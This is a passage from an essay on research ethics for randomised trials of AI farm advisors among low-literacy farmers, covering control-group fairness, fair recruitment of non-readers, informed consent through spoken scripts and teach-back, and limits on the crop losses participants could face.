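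Picchio's main example is a 2007 trial by Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas at 20 Kenyan government clinics. Sixteen clinics offered pregnant women insecticide-treated nets either free or at a discount of at least 90%, and four offered no such discount. Everyone agreed that the nets prevented malaria, but the economist Jeffrey Sachs wanted to give them away, while William Easterly expected people to make better use of a net they had paid for. More women took and used the free nets, and the result helped persuade the Kenyan government to provide free nets. The disagreement is a good reason for varying the price, but it's harder to see how it justifies the four clinics with no discount, unless Kenya could not then have afforded the discount everywhere.

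Picchio doesn't specify who belongs to the expert community. For an AI farm advisor, it should include agronomists and people who have run telephone advice services, because developers tend to believe in their product and users' enthusiasm can mislead, as it did in the Kano study. Farmers should also take part, since they know how a lost harvest would affect them. Experts may disagree about the advisor's effect on farmers in general but still have good reason to expect a woman who can't read to do worse with it. Assigning her at random would then be unfair to her, even if it is fair to the average farmer.

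Policy equipoise rests on the duties of governments, but charities and companies run many advisor trials. Picchio argues that public funding alone doesn't bring a private trial under the principle, but that officials who help to run one must still treat citizens fairly. What charities and companies owe participants is unsettled. A farmer has just as much at stake when a charity runs the trial, so organisers have good reason to apply the test anyway.

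### What people are owed, or what they already have

Suppose experts are unsure whether an AI advisor is better than no advice, but confident that it's worse than a good human advisor. A trial that compares the AI with no advice is then fair only if the control group isn't entitled to the human advisor.

Medical researchers argued over a similar question in the 1990s. Picchio's *What is the Standard of Care in Experimental Development Economics?* describes 16 trials in eleven countries of a short, cheap course of the drug AZT, meant to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Fifteen of the trials gave the control group a placebo, although doctors in rich countries already had a longer course that worked. The longer course cost about $1,000 per woman, while health budgets in the trial countries averaged $10 per person a year. Critics argued that researchers owed every woman in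 the trials the proven treatment. Defenders answered that these women would otherwise have received nothing, and that research had to find something their countries could afford.

Picchio concludes that development economists may generally compare an intervention with whatever people already have. Providing schooling, health care and income is mainly the job of institutions, and if researchers had to make up every shortfall, they could run almost no trials in poor countries. He makes an exception where the duty of rescue applies, because some situations are too dire for a researcher only to observe. MacKay, in *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, objects that the existing situation is too low a standard. If researchers only had to avoid leaving people worse off, they would be allowed to treat people unjustly wherever society already does.

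### The Nairobi water experiment

MacKay was responding to one of the most bitterly disputed trials in development economics, a field whose methods were already under attack. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, denies that randomised trials are a gold standard and warns that some raise serious ethical concerns. His criticisms of method also matter for the ethics, because researchers who learn that an intervention worked in one place, but not why, may be unable to settle disagreements about whether it would work in the next.

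From 2014, Nairobi's water company connected informal settlements to its pipes, and landlords took loans for part of the cost. Many fell behind on their payments. In late 2018, Coville, Galiani and colleagues (2020, *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*) randomly chose 327 indebted compounds to receive a notice from the company telling the landlord to pay, appeal or lose the water supply. The company exempted 996 similar compounds for the length of the study. Its staff delivered 299 notices and cut off 96 compounds, about three-quarters of which had tenants. Nearly all tenants in these areas pay for water through their rent, so they could lose it because of a landlord's debt.

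Landlords who received notices paid considerably more. Nine months later, the researchers found no difference in tenants' mental well-being or access to water. By then the company had reconnected most of the compounds, after their landlords agreed to payment plans.

The original version of *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* presented the trial as a test of whether water companies were right to fear political consequences from cut-offs. It caused an outcry. Two academics and two community activists interviewed residents for *When economists shut off your water* (Africa Is a Country, 2023). One landlord told them that his 95-year-old grandmother and a disabled woman had been forced to use basins as toilets. Others said they had stopped paying because water came one day a week, if at all. In the researchers' own survey, poor service was also the most common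 reason landlords gave for not paying. The researchers had treated the landlords' contracts as consent, but the four writers point out that tenants never signed them. They want every development trial to begin from real uncertainty about which arm is better for its participants. They also call this case extreme and say that most such trials follow fairly good or very good ethical practice.

Kenyans themselves disagreed about the study. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* quotes Kawango Agot, director of a Kenyan research organisation, who thought it unethical to run such a study in such a population. Kwame Owino, who heads a think tank, replied that a Kenyan utility had asked for the test and that the researchers should not be blamed for its choice of methods.

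Coville and colleagues defended the trial by arguing that the company was going to disconnect debtors anyway and that the study spared some of them. In the revised paper, they also claim "genuine ex ante equipoise" about the costs and benefits, because the policy could affect many people in different ways. This uncertainty was probably real, but it concerned the policy as a whole, while the critics were asking about the tenants. A tenant without water is worse off that week, whatever the company later does with the money.

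The researchers' comparison of disconnection rates doesn't show that the study lowered the overall risk of losing service. They note that the company cut off 2.9% of the accounts in the study, while 8% of compounds in two settlements outside it had no service when staff read the meters. But the 8% includes every compound that was disconnected on the day, and the 2.9% counts only new disconnections during the trial. When staff came to deliver the 327 notices, 28 compounds, or almost 9%, had already lost their supply. Devex also reports that the first version of the paper acknowledged in a footnote that the company had rarely enforced its policy in poor areas, which further weakens the claim about what would have happened without the study.

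The ethics board at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, also worried that the study might raise the risk of disconnection, and at first withheld approval for that reason. According to a public statement (IPA, 2020), it approved the plan within days, after the researchers assured it in writing that the risk would not rise. MacKay declined to condemn the trial. He argued that if the company could not keep the water running without some threat of disconnection, it did not owe residents a supply free of that threat, and that finding out whether it could would take a close look at its finances.

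An AI advisor is usually offered in addition to existing services, so a farmer who doesn't get it keeps everything she had. Trials are much harder to defend when the AI replaces something. For example, a ministry might want to know whether an AI line could take over from a human helpline at a fraction of the cost. Experts could be quite uncertain whether the change would be good for the country, since the savings might pay for reaching more people, and still expect the farmers who lose the human adviser to do worse. Organisers should therefore state whose welfare they are uncertain about, and the answer must include the people who will act on the advice. If they say the helpline was closing anyway, the ethics committee should ask for evidence that the decision to close it predates the trial.

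### Is a control group without advice still fair?

The largest trial of FarmerChat registered in Kenya so far began in September 2025 and runs until March 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a cluster trial of about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, divided into four groups of 150 villages. In the first group, households get help installing the app and phrasing questions. In the second, farmers watch a short video about a local farmer, intended to raise their aspirations and encourage new ways of thinking. The third group gets both and the fourth gets neither, so the researchers can measure the effects of the app and the video separately and together. The main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and farmers' ability to make decisions. Harvests, income and food security are secondary outcomes.

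Farmers without the app keep whatever advice they have now. FarmerChat is publicly available, so the trial doesn't prevent them from using it, but some may install it on their own, which would make the comparison less clear. The registration does not mention any help for the control villages after the trial.

Nobody could say with confidence that the app is better than what farmers already have. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 96% of the 450 Kenyan users interviewed said their farming had improved. But when the researchers compared what farmers said they had done with the app's advice, only 49% of the actions matched even partly. Farmers may have had good reasons to depart from the advice, but when they did, the result is hard to credit to the app. This leaves enough doubt to make it fair to give the comparison group no app, if that is otherwise the right comparison.

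The best reason to question it comes from a telephone service without AI. Ama Krushi, in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers a free recorded message each week, timed to the weather and suited to their type of land. Farmers can also record a question, which an agronomist answers within a few days. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a randomly chosen half. In surveys of the first 5,204 recruits over two seasons, farmers with the service harvested 4.1% more rice on average and had a 1.7% higher yield per hectare. The benefits seemed to depend on the weather. Where heavy rain submerged fields in the first year, farmers with the service harvested about 9% more than those without it. Where rain was short in the second year, severe crop losses were 21% less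 common among farmers with the service. It did not benefit farmers hit by sudden river floods.

These results call for caution. Satellite estimates covering all 13,675 farmers showed a gain in the first year but none in the second, perhaps because the researchers had not updated their measurements of the land under rice. Two of the four researchers worked for the organisation that developed the service, and a third sat on its board. Still, Ama Krushi cost only $0.37 per farmer per year when the state took it over, and it has since grown to almost seven million users. In Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, the researchers argue that such services can now have a significant impact at government scale.

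If they are right, a control group without advice lacks something that a poor state can provide. The Odisha trial's control group was easier to justify, because the organisers did not yet have this evidence. Even so, they kept five districts out of the statewide rollout for the study, so farmers there probably waited longer for advice. Anyone who tests an AI advisor in Odisha today should keep the weekly messages running in every arm.

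Nakuru is a harder case. Under Picchio's standard, the control villages are treated fairly because they lose nothing. Under MacKay's main standard, fairness depends on whether Kenya could sustain a similar service and whether a result for rice in Odisha applies to maize in Nakuru. The price looks affordable, but Ama Krushi had 2.7 million users to share its costs, and much of its benefit came in particular kinds of bad weather. A plain control was still defensible in Nakuru in 2025, but each further success for recorded advice will make plain controls harder to defend in later trials.

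### Three ways to treat the comparison group

| Design | What the comparison group gets | When it is fair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain control | Whatever people would have had without the trial | Experts doubt that the advisor beats this, and nobody loses a proven service or waits longer for one | Cannot show whether the AI beats cheaper advice |
| Active comparison | A proven alternative, such as recorded messages or a human helpline | Experts doubt which service is better | Needs many more people, because the gap is probably small |
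| Phased rollout | The advisor, at a later date | Organisers cannot reach everyone at once, and will stop if early results are bad | The comparison ends once everyone has the advisor |

An active comparison would be particularly useful when the users have low literacy. In the first season in Odisha, only 4% of farmers with the service recorded a question, so most of the benefit must have come from messages sent unprompted. Cole and colleagues suggest that farmers with low digital literacy may avoid the question line. Most of their sample could read, so the pattern may be stronger among people who can't. An AI advisor that waits for a question could help these farmers less than a cheap recording, and researchers couldn't detect this by comparing the advisor only with no advice.

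The obstacle is size. The number of participants that a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the difference it is meant to detect:

*n* ∝ 1/*d*²

Cole and colleagues designed their trial of 13,675 farmers to detect a 3% difference in yield. Detecting a 1% difference between an AI advisor and recorded messages with the same methods would take nine times as many farmers, or about 123,000. Few research budgets could cover a trial that large. Organisers can instead run the comparison inside a service that already has millions of users, or measure a more direct effect of the advice, such as whether farmers apply the right dose, where the difference may be larger.

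A trial whose control group gets no intervention can still be too small to detect the advisor's effect. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), Abate and colleagues register a trial of FarmerChat in 317 villages. In one arm, government farm advisers learn to use the app. In another, they also introduce it to farmers, and in the control villages they get no training. With about 2,600 households, the researchers expect to be able to detect a change in farm revenue of about 21% or more. With Ama Krushi in Odisha, harvests rose by about 4%. Harvest and revenue are different measures, but if FarmerChat were about as good as Ama Krushi, this trial would probably miss its effect on revenue. The trial has a better chance of detecting changes in farming practice. If it finds no detectable change in revenue, the organisers should not present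 that as evidence that the app fails.

Extra trial arms can show which part of a package works. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that combines AI advice with notifications to help farmers and local suppliers coordinate. The full trial will add an arm that receives only the AI advice. Farmers in the control group keep the usual service, which already includes advice from those suppliers. The full trial can therefore also show whether AI advice adds anything to that service.

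The organisers of an advisor trial should promise the control group the advisor only if it turns out to help, even though a phased rollout to everyone often looks kinder. In a well-known Kenyan trial of deworming drugs, which Picchio describes, 75 schools were split into three groups. One group received the drugs at once, another a year later and the last one after that. The organisers could safely promise to treat everyone because doctors already knew that the drugs worked against worms. The organisers of an advisor trial don't know that their product is safe, so if they fix the later dates in advance, they may have to give the control group a harmful advisor.

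### Who takes part

Of the 450 FarmerChat users whom 60 Decibels interviewed, 51% had been to university, polytechnic or beyond, 12% had stopped at primary school, and 1% had no education. Four in five named text search among the most useful features, and one in five named voice. 60 Decibels concludes that the app isn't reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy.

These farmers had found the app and chosen to use it. The Nakuru trial recruits village by village, so it should include more people with little schooling. But the app runs on a smartphone, and according to figures 60 Decibels cites, only 50% of men and 42% of women in Kenya have access to one. The trial's public registration lists no separate result for people who can't read.

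An average can hide harm to participants who can't read. Suppose that an advisor raises harvests by 5% for farmers who can read and lowers them by 5% for those who can't, because they mishear doses and can't check them against the container. If nine in ten participants can read, the average gain is 0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 5%, or 4%, which would match the gain from the Odisha service and look like a success. If a ministry then offers the advisor in a district where half the farmers can't read, the average gain there is zero, and half the farmers are worse off. These numbers are invented, but in a trial of an AI business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs, strong performers gained while weak ones did worse.

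Including a handful of non-readers would not solve the problem. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so if 1% of participants can't read, the margin for them alone is about ten times as wide as for the whole trial. The organisers would have no useful result for this group. The advisor would first be properly tested on non-readers after its release, when the trial's staff had left and nobody was measuring harvests. The people least able to spot an error would therefore face the untested risk without the protections that the educated participants had.

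Organisers who leave out non-readers often mean to protect them. *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (The Publication Plan, 2025) describes how guidance meant to protect pregnant women led to their exclusion from clinical trials. But people left out of a trial also miss any benefits it brings. In the Kenyan survey, women tended to have less education than men, and fewer of them found the app's information easy to understand (58% against 66%). Yet 72% of women used the advice in ways that changed how they farmed, against 58% of men. Women were also much more likely to have discovered the app through training, which may explain the difference. Excluding less educated people to protect them might have kept out some of those who gained most.

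Testing an AI advisor on people with low literacy can be just as unfair as leaving them out. A company might try a rough early version on villagers who can't read, because they are cheap to recruit and seldom complain, and then sell the finished product to commercial farms. The villagers would bear the risks of developing a product that benefits others.

To select participants fairly, researchers first need to find out who can read. Field staff can ask each recruit to read a short sentence aloud in her own language, which takes a minute and works better than asking about schooling. The researchers can then assign readers and non-readers to the arms separately, so that chance doesn't leave one arm with most of the non-readers, and recruit enough non-readers to measure the advisor's effect on them separately. If earlier tests have shown that the voice system struggles with non-readers' dialect,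 they can start with supervised use while others use it with less supervision. The organisers should hold back general release to non-readers until the trial has produced results for that group. If there is only enough money to study one group properly, they should choose the one the advisor is meant to serve.

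## Consent from people who cannot read the form or judge the risk

To measure an AI advisor's effect on people who can't read, a trial has to ask hundreds of them to consent to something they can't read about and may never have used. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of consent. Low literacy doesn't remove one of these, capacity, which is the basic ability to make the decision. A woman who runs a farm without reading can decide whether to join a trial. Low literacy does complicate the other four: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the decision itself, which researchers have to record.

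Disclosure means telling people about the trial's purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. People who cannot read depend on a spoken version, which is hard to keep consistent in the Gambia because the main local languages have no standard written form. Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues (2014) explain in *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* that field staff there interpret an English document aloud. Two recruits may therefore hear different accounts of the same trial.

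Understanding suffers because a listener who misses a sentence has to ask about it, often in front of someone with far more education. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) covers a Canadian study in which 10% of participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions, and most of them could read.

Consent is voluntary only if the person is free to refuse. People who can't read often rely on a nurse, an official or a charity worker to handle forms, and the same person may control their access to medicine, seed or cash. Relatives and village leaders may also expect a say in the decision. Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies from sub-Saharan Africa in *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension* and noted that researchers have little guidance for places where the individual doesn't decide alone.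 To record consent, someone who can't write usually puts a thumbprint on a page that she can't check.

### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of what people in clinical trials, or their parents, understood about the trial they had joined.

| Point | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to leave at any time | 76% |
| Participation is voluntary | 75% |
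| Risks and side effects | 67% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 55% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53% |
| Random assignment | 52% |

More people understood that they could leave than understood how the trial worked or what it might do to them. The gap between the two figures for risk shows that people can recognise a risk on a list without being able to name one. Studies that used open questions generally found less understanding than studies that offered a choice of answers. Many people will therefore answer "yes" without understanding when a field worker asks, "Do you understand that there are risks?"

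These averages probably overstate how much poor farmers in a trial would understand. About four-fifths of the groups studied were in middle- or high-income countries. People with less schooling were less likely to understand random assignment, placebo or their right to leave the trial, and participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse. Tam and colleagues suggest that patients there may fear their doctor's disapproval. They also found that participants' understanding had not improved in 30 years.

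*Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia where 47% of participants understood the risks, but only 27% knew they could withdraw and only 26% knew the survey was research. Participants may have mistaken the weighing and measuring of hungry people for the start of food aid. A charity that already gives out seed or cash could easily create the same confusion when it offers people an AI advisor.

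Schooling and literacy only imperfectly predict who will understand a trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska cite a malaria vaccine study in Mali and the United States in which literacy made no significant difference to understanding, although 91% of the Malian adults gave a fingerprint instead of a signature. In another Malian study, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. Understanding seems to depend heavily on how researchers explain the trial and to whom.

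### Better explanations

The most useful test of a better way to explain a trial to participants comes from the Gambia. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 311 adults who were about to join a malaria treatment trial, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal schooling. The researchers randomly assigned 155 of them to watch a 19-minute film in their own language, in which trial staff acted out the procedures and animations showed side effects. The other 156 heard the usual spoken explanation, which took 30 to 35 minutes.

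Everyone then answered 26 spoken questions. The median score that day was 64% after the film and 40% after the talk, and the film group stayed ahead at every visit up to day 28. Women scored six points below men after the talk but only one point below after the film. In later group discussions, most people who had heard the talk thought it morally wrong to leave a study early, while most who had seen the film knew they could. One viewer had always assumed the doctors would be angry if people left early.

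A typical viewer of the film still missed about a third of the marks. A few people found it repetitive or preferred a person they could question. People also forgot over time, and the researchers projected that a typical person's score would halve within 41 days of the talk or 67 days of the film. A growing season lasts longer than either period, so a farmer who understood the risk at planting may have forgotten it by the time she sprays.

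*Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations* (Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in Malawi that used a story about farming to explain a medical trial. The researchers invited back 36 women who had scored under 75% on questions about a trial of HIV-prevention gels. Half heard the standard explanation again, and the other half heard a story about potato farmers who draw numbers from a hat to decide which of 100 identical bags each will take home. Fifty bags hold a new fertiliser and fifty hold a useless lookalike, and neither the farmers nor their advisers know which is which. The presenter then related each part of the story to the gel trial, and the women put the points in their own words.

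Of the 18 women who heard the story, 13 scored above 75%, compared with none of the 18 in the other group. The story session lasted about half an hour longer, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. Ten of the 36 women also had some secondary schooling. Even so, the difference is large for such a small study. The story would need little adaptation for a trial of a farm advisor, because the farmers really would be drawing lots for a farming product.

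A tuberculosis prevention trial in Botswana required applicants to show that they understood the trial before they could enrol. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes the quiz they took, which had 20 true-or-false statements and a pass mark of 16. Applicants who failed went over the trial again with a nurse and had one more attempt. Of those who enrolled, 80% had passed the first time, and staff turned away only 25 people for failing twice. When nurses repeated the quiz during the trial, the pass rate fell to 63%, then rose to 72% and 76% in later rounds as the nurses reviewed the points participants had missed.

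The English version of one statement said that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana translation said that it would help protect the liver. The researchers confirmed the error only while analysing the results, when they asked eight independent speakers to translate the statement back into English. They could have done the same check before recruitment at almost no cost.

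Each of these studies measured what people remembered or could explain. The Botswana quiz mainly tested recall, while the Gambian questionnaire tested recall and used open questions to test understanding. None of the studies showed that people made better decisions about whether to join. Participants in Malawi had no decision to make, because the gel trial had already ended.

Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, came closer to studying decisions. They interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, half of whom could read at most single letters. A language model summarised financial apps' privacy policies in simple terms and translated the summaries into Urdu, and software read them aloud. The researchers then added AI-generated pictures of the worst that could happen, such as a stranger tracking someone's home.

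At first, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident about installing an app. After the audio, 86% of the men and 42% of the women were cautious, and after the pictures, more than 90% of both groups were. These figures may be unreliable because the starting percentages given for the men add up to more than 100, there was no comparison group, and the workers may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

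More importantly, greater caution is better only if the app is bad. The researchers made the pictures alarming on purpose, which is defensible for loan apps that blackmail borrowers, but the same pictures could frighten a farmer away from an advisor that would have helped her. Researchers could test whether an explanation improves decisions by describing two services, one sound and one plainly dangerous. If the explanation works, people will turn down the dangerous one and still consider the other.

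Eight of the workers interviewed in Lahore relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install apps, so someone else saw the permission requests and tapped "allow". In an advisor trial, a nephew who sets up his aunt's phone can't consent for her, and the owner of a phone shared by three households can't consent for the other users.

### A spoken script

The organisers of an AI trial have to explain some things that don't come up in a drug trial. A farmer who hears a fluent voice in her own language has good reason to think a person is speaking, so they need to tell her it is software. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, discuss the worry that human-like replies are manipulative because they lead people to see human qualities the software doesn't have. She also needs to know that the voice can sound certain and be wrong, and that its answers can change from one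 call to the next.

Participants also need to know who may hear their recordings. One of the Lahore workers believed that other people could see his photos only if he sent them himself. Someone who believes this won't gather from "we protect your data" that strangers may listen to her talk about her debts. Finally, she needs to know how to refuse or leave, and that she won't lose any service she already has if she does.

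For a trial in which every farmer keeps an existing helpline, a field worker might say this:

> My name is Lakshmi and I work for the university. We are testing a telephone service that gives farming advice, because we do not know yet whether it helps farmers. The voice on the telephone is a machine, not a person, and it has never seen your field. It can sound very sure and still be wrong. If it tells you the wrong amount of pesticide, you could lose your crop or become ill. It may also give two different answers to the same question. If that happens, do not spray. Call the helpline and ask a person. You would draw a number from a bag to decide whether you get the service this season. We will record your calls. Three people at the university and two at the company that built the machine may listen to them. We delete the recordings after one year. You can say no today, or stop on any later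 day by telling me or by pressing nine during a call, and you do not have to give a reason. Whatever you decide, you keep the helpline and everything else you have now.

This takes about two minutes to say. A full consent conversation is longer and covers other matters, such as who pays if the advice causes a loss. The script contains what the farmer should be able to explain in her own words, a check that health workers call teach-back. The field worker asks three questions:

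1. "Your neighbour hears the voice and says it sounds like an expert, so you should do what it says. What do you tell her?" The farmer should say that the voice is a machine and can be wrong, and name something she could lose.
2. "Who may hear what you say on the telephone?" She should mention people at the university and at the company.
3. "Next month you want to stop. What do you do, and what happens to the helpline?" She should know one way to stop, and that she keeps the helpline.

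None of the questions covers the random draw, although random assignment is what trial participants most often misunderstand. A farmer who doesn't understand why she drew a number is in much less danger than one who thinks the machine is an expert.

After a wrong answer, the field worker explains that point again with a different example and asks about it in a new way. Wieten, Blythe and Magnus describe a similar procedure in a study of consent to biobanks, which store tissue and data for research. People who got an item wrong reviewed that part of the form, then answered another question on it. If the farmer is still wrong after a second explanation, the field worker offers to come back another day, when a relative or friend can join the farmer. Nobody should enrol if they still think the voice is a person, don't know that others will hear their calls, or don't know how to leave the trial.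 A farmer who knows all this but can't say what might go wrong is a harder case. Anyone who says no can go without answering any questions.

The farmer needs all three points, so the field worker shouldn't add them up into a score. Botswana's pass mark allowed four wrong answers, and all four could have concerned risk. True-or-false statements also reward guessing. Suppose that someone knows 12 of the 20 answers and guesses the other eight. She passes if at least four guesses are right, and the chance of that is

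(70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 163/256 ≈ 64%.

The terms in the brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly four, five, six, seven or eight guesses right. An open question is harder to answer correctly by guessing, but a coached participant can still recite an answer, so the field worker should vary the example.

Wrong answers also reveal faults in the script. If one farmer in five misunderstands the passage about recordings, the team should rewrite it. In the Gambian pilot, reviewers found that a narrator had left out nausea and had used the phrase for lower abdominal pain when he meant abdominal pain in general. Some listeners also objected that the Fula narration was in the wrong dialect. Because people forget, the team should repeat the three questions about once a month, and always before the spraying season.

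Allen and colleagues see real advantages in using language models for consent, including teach-back and a complete transcript. The advisor being tested also already works in the participant's language and is always available. But if it runs the consent conversation, it may give false answers about the trial, and it can miss hesitation that a person would notice. Participants would also have to rely on the advisor's own account of its reliability, which they can't check. A recorded voice or film is safer because the team can approve every word in advance, and a person should then ask the questions. Allen and colleagues argue that researchers should remain fully accountable for the consent, whatever tools they use.

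### Witnesses and recordings

In the Gambian pilot, about 90% of participants gave a thumbprint in front of an impartial witness. To be useful in an advisor trial, the witness has to read the approved text, understand the field worker's language, and check that what the field worker says matches the text. The witness should also watch for pressure and be free to stop the conversation.

A suitable witness can be hard to find. In a small village, the people who read well may be the schoolteacher, the shopkeeper who sells pesticide and the official who hands out subsidies. A farmer who owes the shopkeeper money may not feel free to refuse in front of him. The organisers should therefore let her choose the witness or reject the one they suggest, and they shouldn't pay the witness according to how many people enrol. A witness can confirm that she heard a fair explanation and agreed freely but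 can't know what she understood, so the record should also include her teach-back answers.

An audio recording preserves the explanation of the trial, a participant's answers and her agreement. Supervisors can listen to a sample of recordings to find field workers who rush through the risks. The participant can call a free number to hear the explanation again or play it to her daughter, much as someone who can read could take the form home. But the recording also contains her voice and perhaps her name, so the field worker must ask permission before recording. People who don't want to be recorded can have a witness instead.

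The way consent is recorded can affect how free people feel. A Gambian participant told Afolabi and colleagues, "When you put your hand in that paper, then you have promised". A thumbprint is meant to show that a participant agreed freely, but if it feels like a promise, it may make it harder for her to leave. A spoken yes may feel less binding, though none of these studies compared the two. After taking a thumbprint, the field worker should say that it isn't a promise to stay. Bhutta complained more than twenty years ago that foreign-funded research in developing countries focused on documenting consent instead of making sure people understood. The same criticism would apply to a trial that collected every thumbprint but whose participants gave poor teach-back answers.

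### When a good explanation fails

Suppose a farmer knows that the voice is a machine, and understands who will hear her calls and how to leave the trial. She wants to join, but after several good explanations she still can't say what might happen if she follows a wrong answer. Does her agreement entitle the organisers to expose her to that risk?

On the standard view, consent is valid only if people understand what researchers are required to tell them. International guidelines for health research require researchers to disclose 26 items and make sure the person has adequately understood them. Consent is meant to let people protect their own interests, which they can't do if they don't grasp the danger. Requiring understanding is also fairer. *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, a proposal about medical treatment, would make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients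 understand, in order to reduce inequality. If disclosure were enough, well-educated people would usually still end up informed, but people with low literacy would not.

On the standard view, consent is valid only if participants understand what they are agreeing to. If roughly half the people in clinical trials don't understand random assignment, many respectable trials therefore lack valid consent. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, thinks this shows that the view is wrong. He argues, as he first did in 2003, that the view mistakes an ideal for a minimum standard and makes researchers wholly responsible for what participants understand. In his view, researchers must disclose the facts properly and the participant must agree freely, but her consent can be valid even if she misunderstands what they told her.

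His argument, as Bromwich (2014) points out in a reply, *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, covers only trials that independent reviewers have approved and that offer participants more benefit than risk, not counting any benefit to society. In such a trial, a person's interests are protected even if she doesn't understand it, because the trial is good for her anyway. Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify. Even a comparison of two accepted drugs usually adds blood tests or scans that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient.

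That objection is weaker for an AI advisor, since the extra procedures are mostly surveys and recordings. More seriously, the expert uncertainty that makes random assignment fair also prevents reviewers from assuring the farmer that joining is good for her. Sreenivasan's argument would fit best after the trial had produced its results, but by then it would no longer be needed.

Everyone accepts a refusal made in ignorance, and Sreenivasan also asks why we should treat consent given in ignorance differently. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses a procedure in ignorance may miss a benefit but nobody has wronged her, whereas a researcher who operates on a person without valid consent violates her rights. The farmer's situation is less clear-cut, because nobody touches her and she sprays the field herself. She permits the organisers to record her and give her advice that may be wrong. If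 she thinks the advice has been tested, they are relying on her mistake to get her to bear a risk for their benefit.

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich separate disclosure from understanding. They compare two researchers who each tell a volunteer about the same two risks of a drug and add that there may be unknown ones. The drug also has a third risk, which one researcher cannot know about and the other conceals. Both volunteers understand the same things, but only the deceived volunteer's consent is invalid. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to stop researchers from controlling the decision by withholding or distorting facts. So if the developers know that their advisor does badly in the farmer's dialect and say nothing, her consent is invalid even if she answers every question correctly.

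In their view, a participant has to understand much less. She must know that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to. She doesn't have to understand the risks, because people can validly agree to things whose risks nobody knows. On this account, the farmer's consent seems valid.

Whether her consent is valid then depends largely on what counts as "what she is agreeing to". Pinto (2025) argues in *When understanding fails* that participants in some COVID-19 vaccine trials had to understand the trial's purpose to consent validly. In trials that gave increasing doses, for example, they had to know why the doses were rising. Similarly, someone who thinks she is getting proven advice has not agreed to a test of whether the advice is any good. The possibility of error therefore belongs in the description of the trial, not just in the list of risks.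 The farmer knows that the machine can be wrong, so she meets this standard too, but barely. She would not meet it if she could only repeat that the voice is a machine.

Even if the farmer's consent is valid, it may be wrong to enrol her. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He may know enough to give valid consent, but they agree that it would be wrong to enrol him if he doesn't grasp the serious risks. Researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and Millum and Bromwich argue that this duty grows stricter as the stakes rise. This is the most convincing answer to the farmer's case. Her agreement is enough for advice on when to plant a few rows of beans, but not for unchecked advice that her whole harvest depends on.

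### A limit on what she can lose

If the farmer can't weigh the risk, someone else has to limit it. An ethics committee might require only that the expected benefit to her exceed the expected harm, but that would still permit a rare disaster. Suppose that a harvest is worth $400, and that the advisor raises it by 5% for 99 farmers in every 100 and destroys it for the other one. The average gain is

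0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $400 = $15.80.

A trial can look good for participants on average even if one farmer in a hundred loses a year's income. The limit on risk should therefore apply to the worst loss that the advice could plausibly cause, as well as to the average.

Asking the farmer to try the advice on a tenth of her field would cut the largest crop loss in this example to $40. But the organisers can't make her keep to that, and a dose that poisons her is just as dangerous in a small plot. Restricting what the advisor may say is more reliable. For example, it could answer questions about planting dates and pass every question about pesticide to an agronomist. A health advisor could send anyone with a sick infant to a nurse, and a money advisor could decline to recommend loans. Farmers should help set the limit, because they know which losses a household can survive.

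Critics may call this paternalistic, with some justification. The farmer is an adult who already takes bigger risks every season when she buys seed on credit or follows the shopkeeper's advice. Outsiders who would never supervise those choices want to protect her from a telephone service. Some people also don't want long explanations. *Participants’ perceptions and understanding of a malaria clinical trial in Bangladesh* quotes a patient who said, "I do not need to understand well. I am cured from my disease".

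That patient already knew the treatment had worked, whereas the farmer has to decide before anyone knows whether the advisor works. The limit also mainly restricts the organisers, who may not test their product on her under terms she can't assess. She can still buy seed on credit and use any advice service open to the public. This reply is weaker if the trial is the only way to get the advisor, because she then loses something she wants. If the advisor turns out to be good, restricting it to a tenth of her field would cut her gain from $20 to $2.

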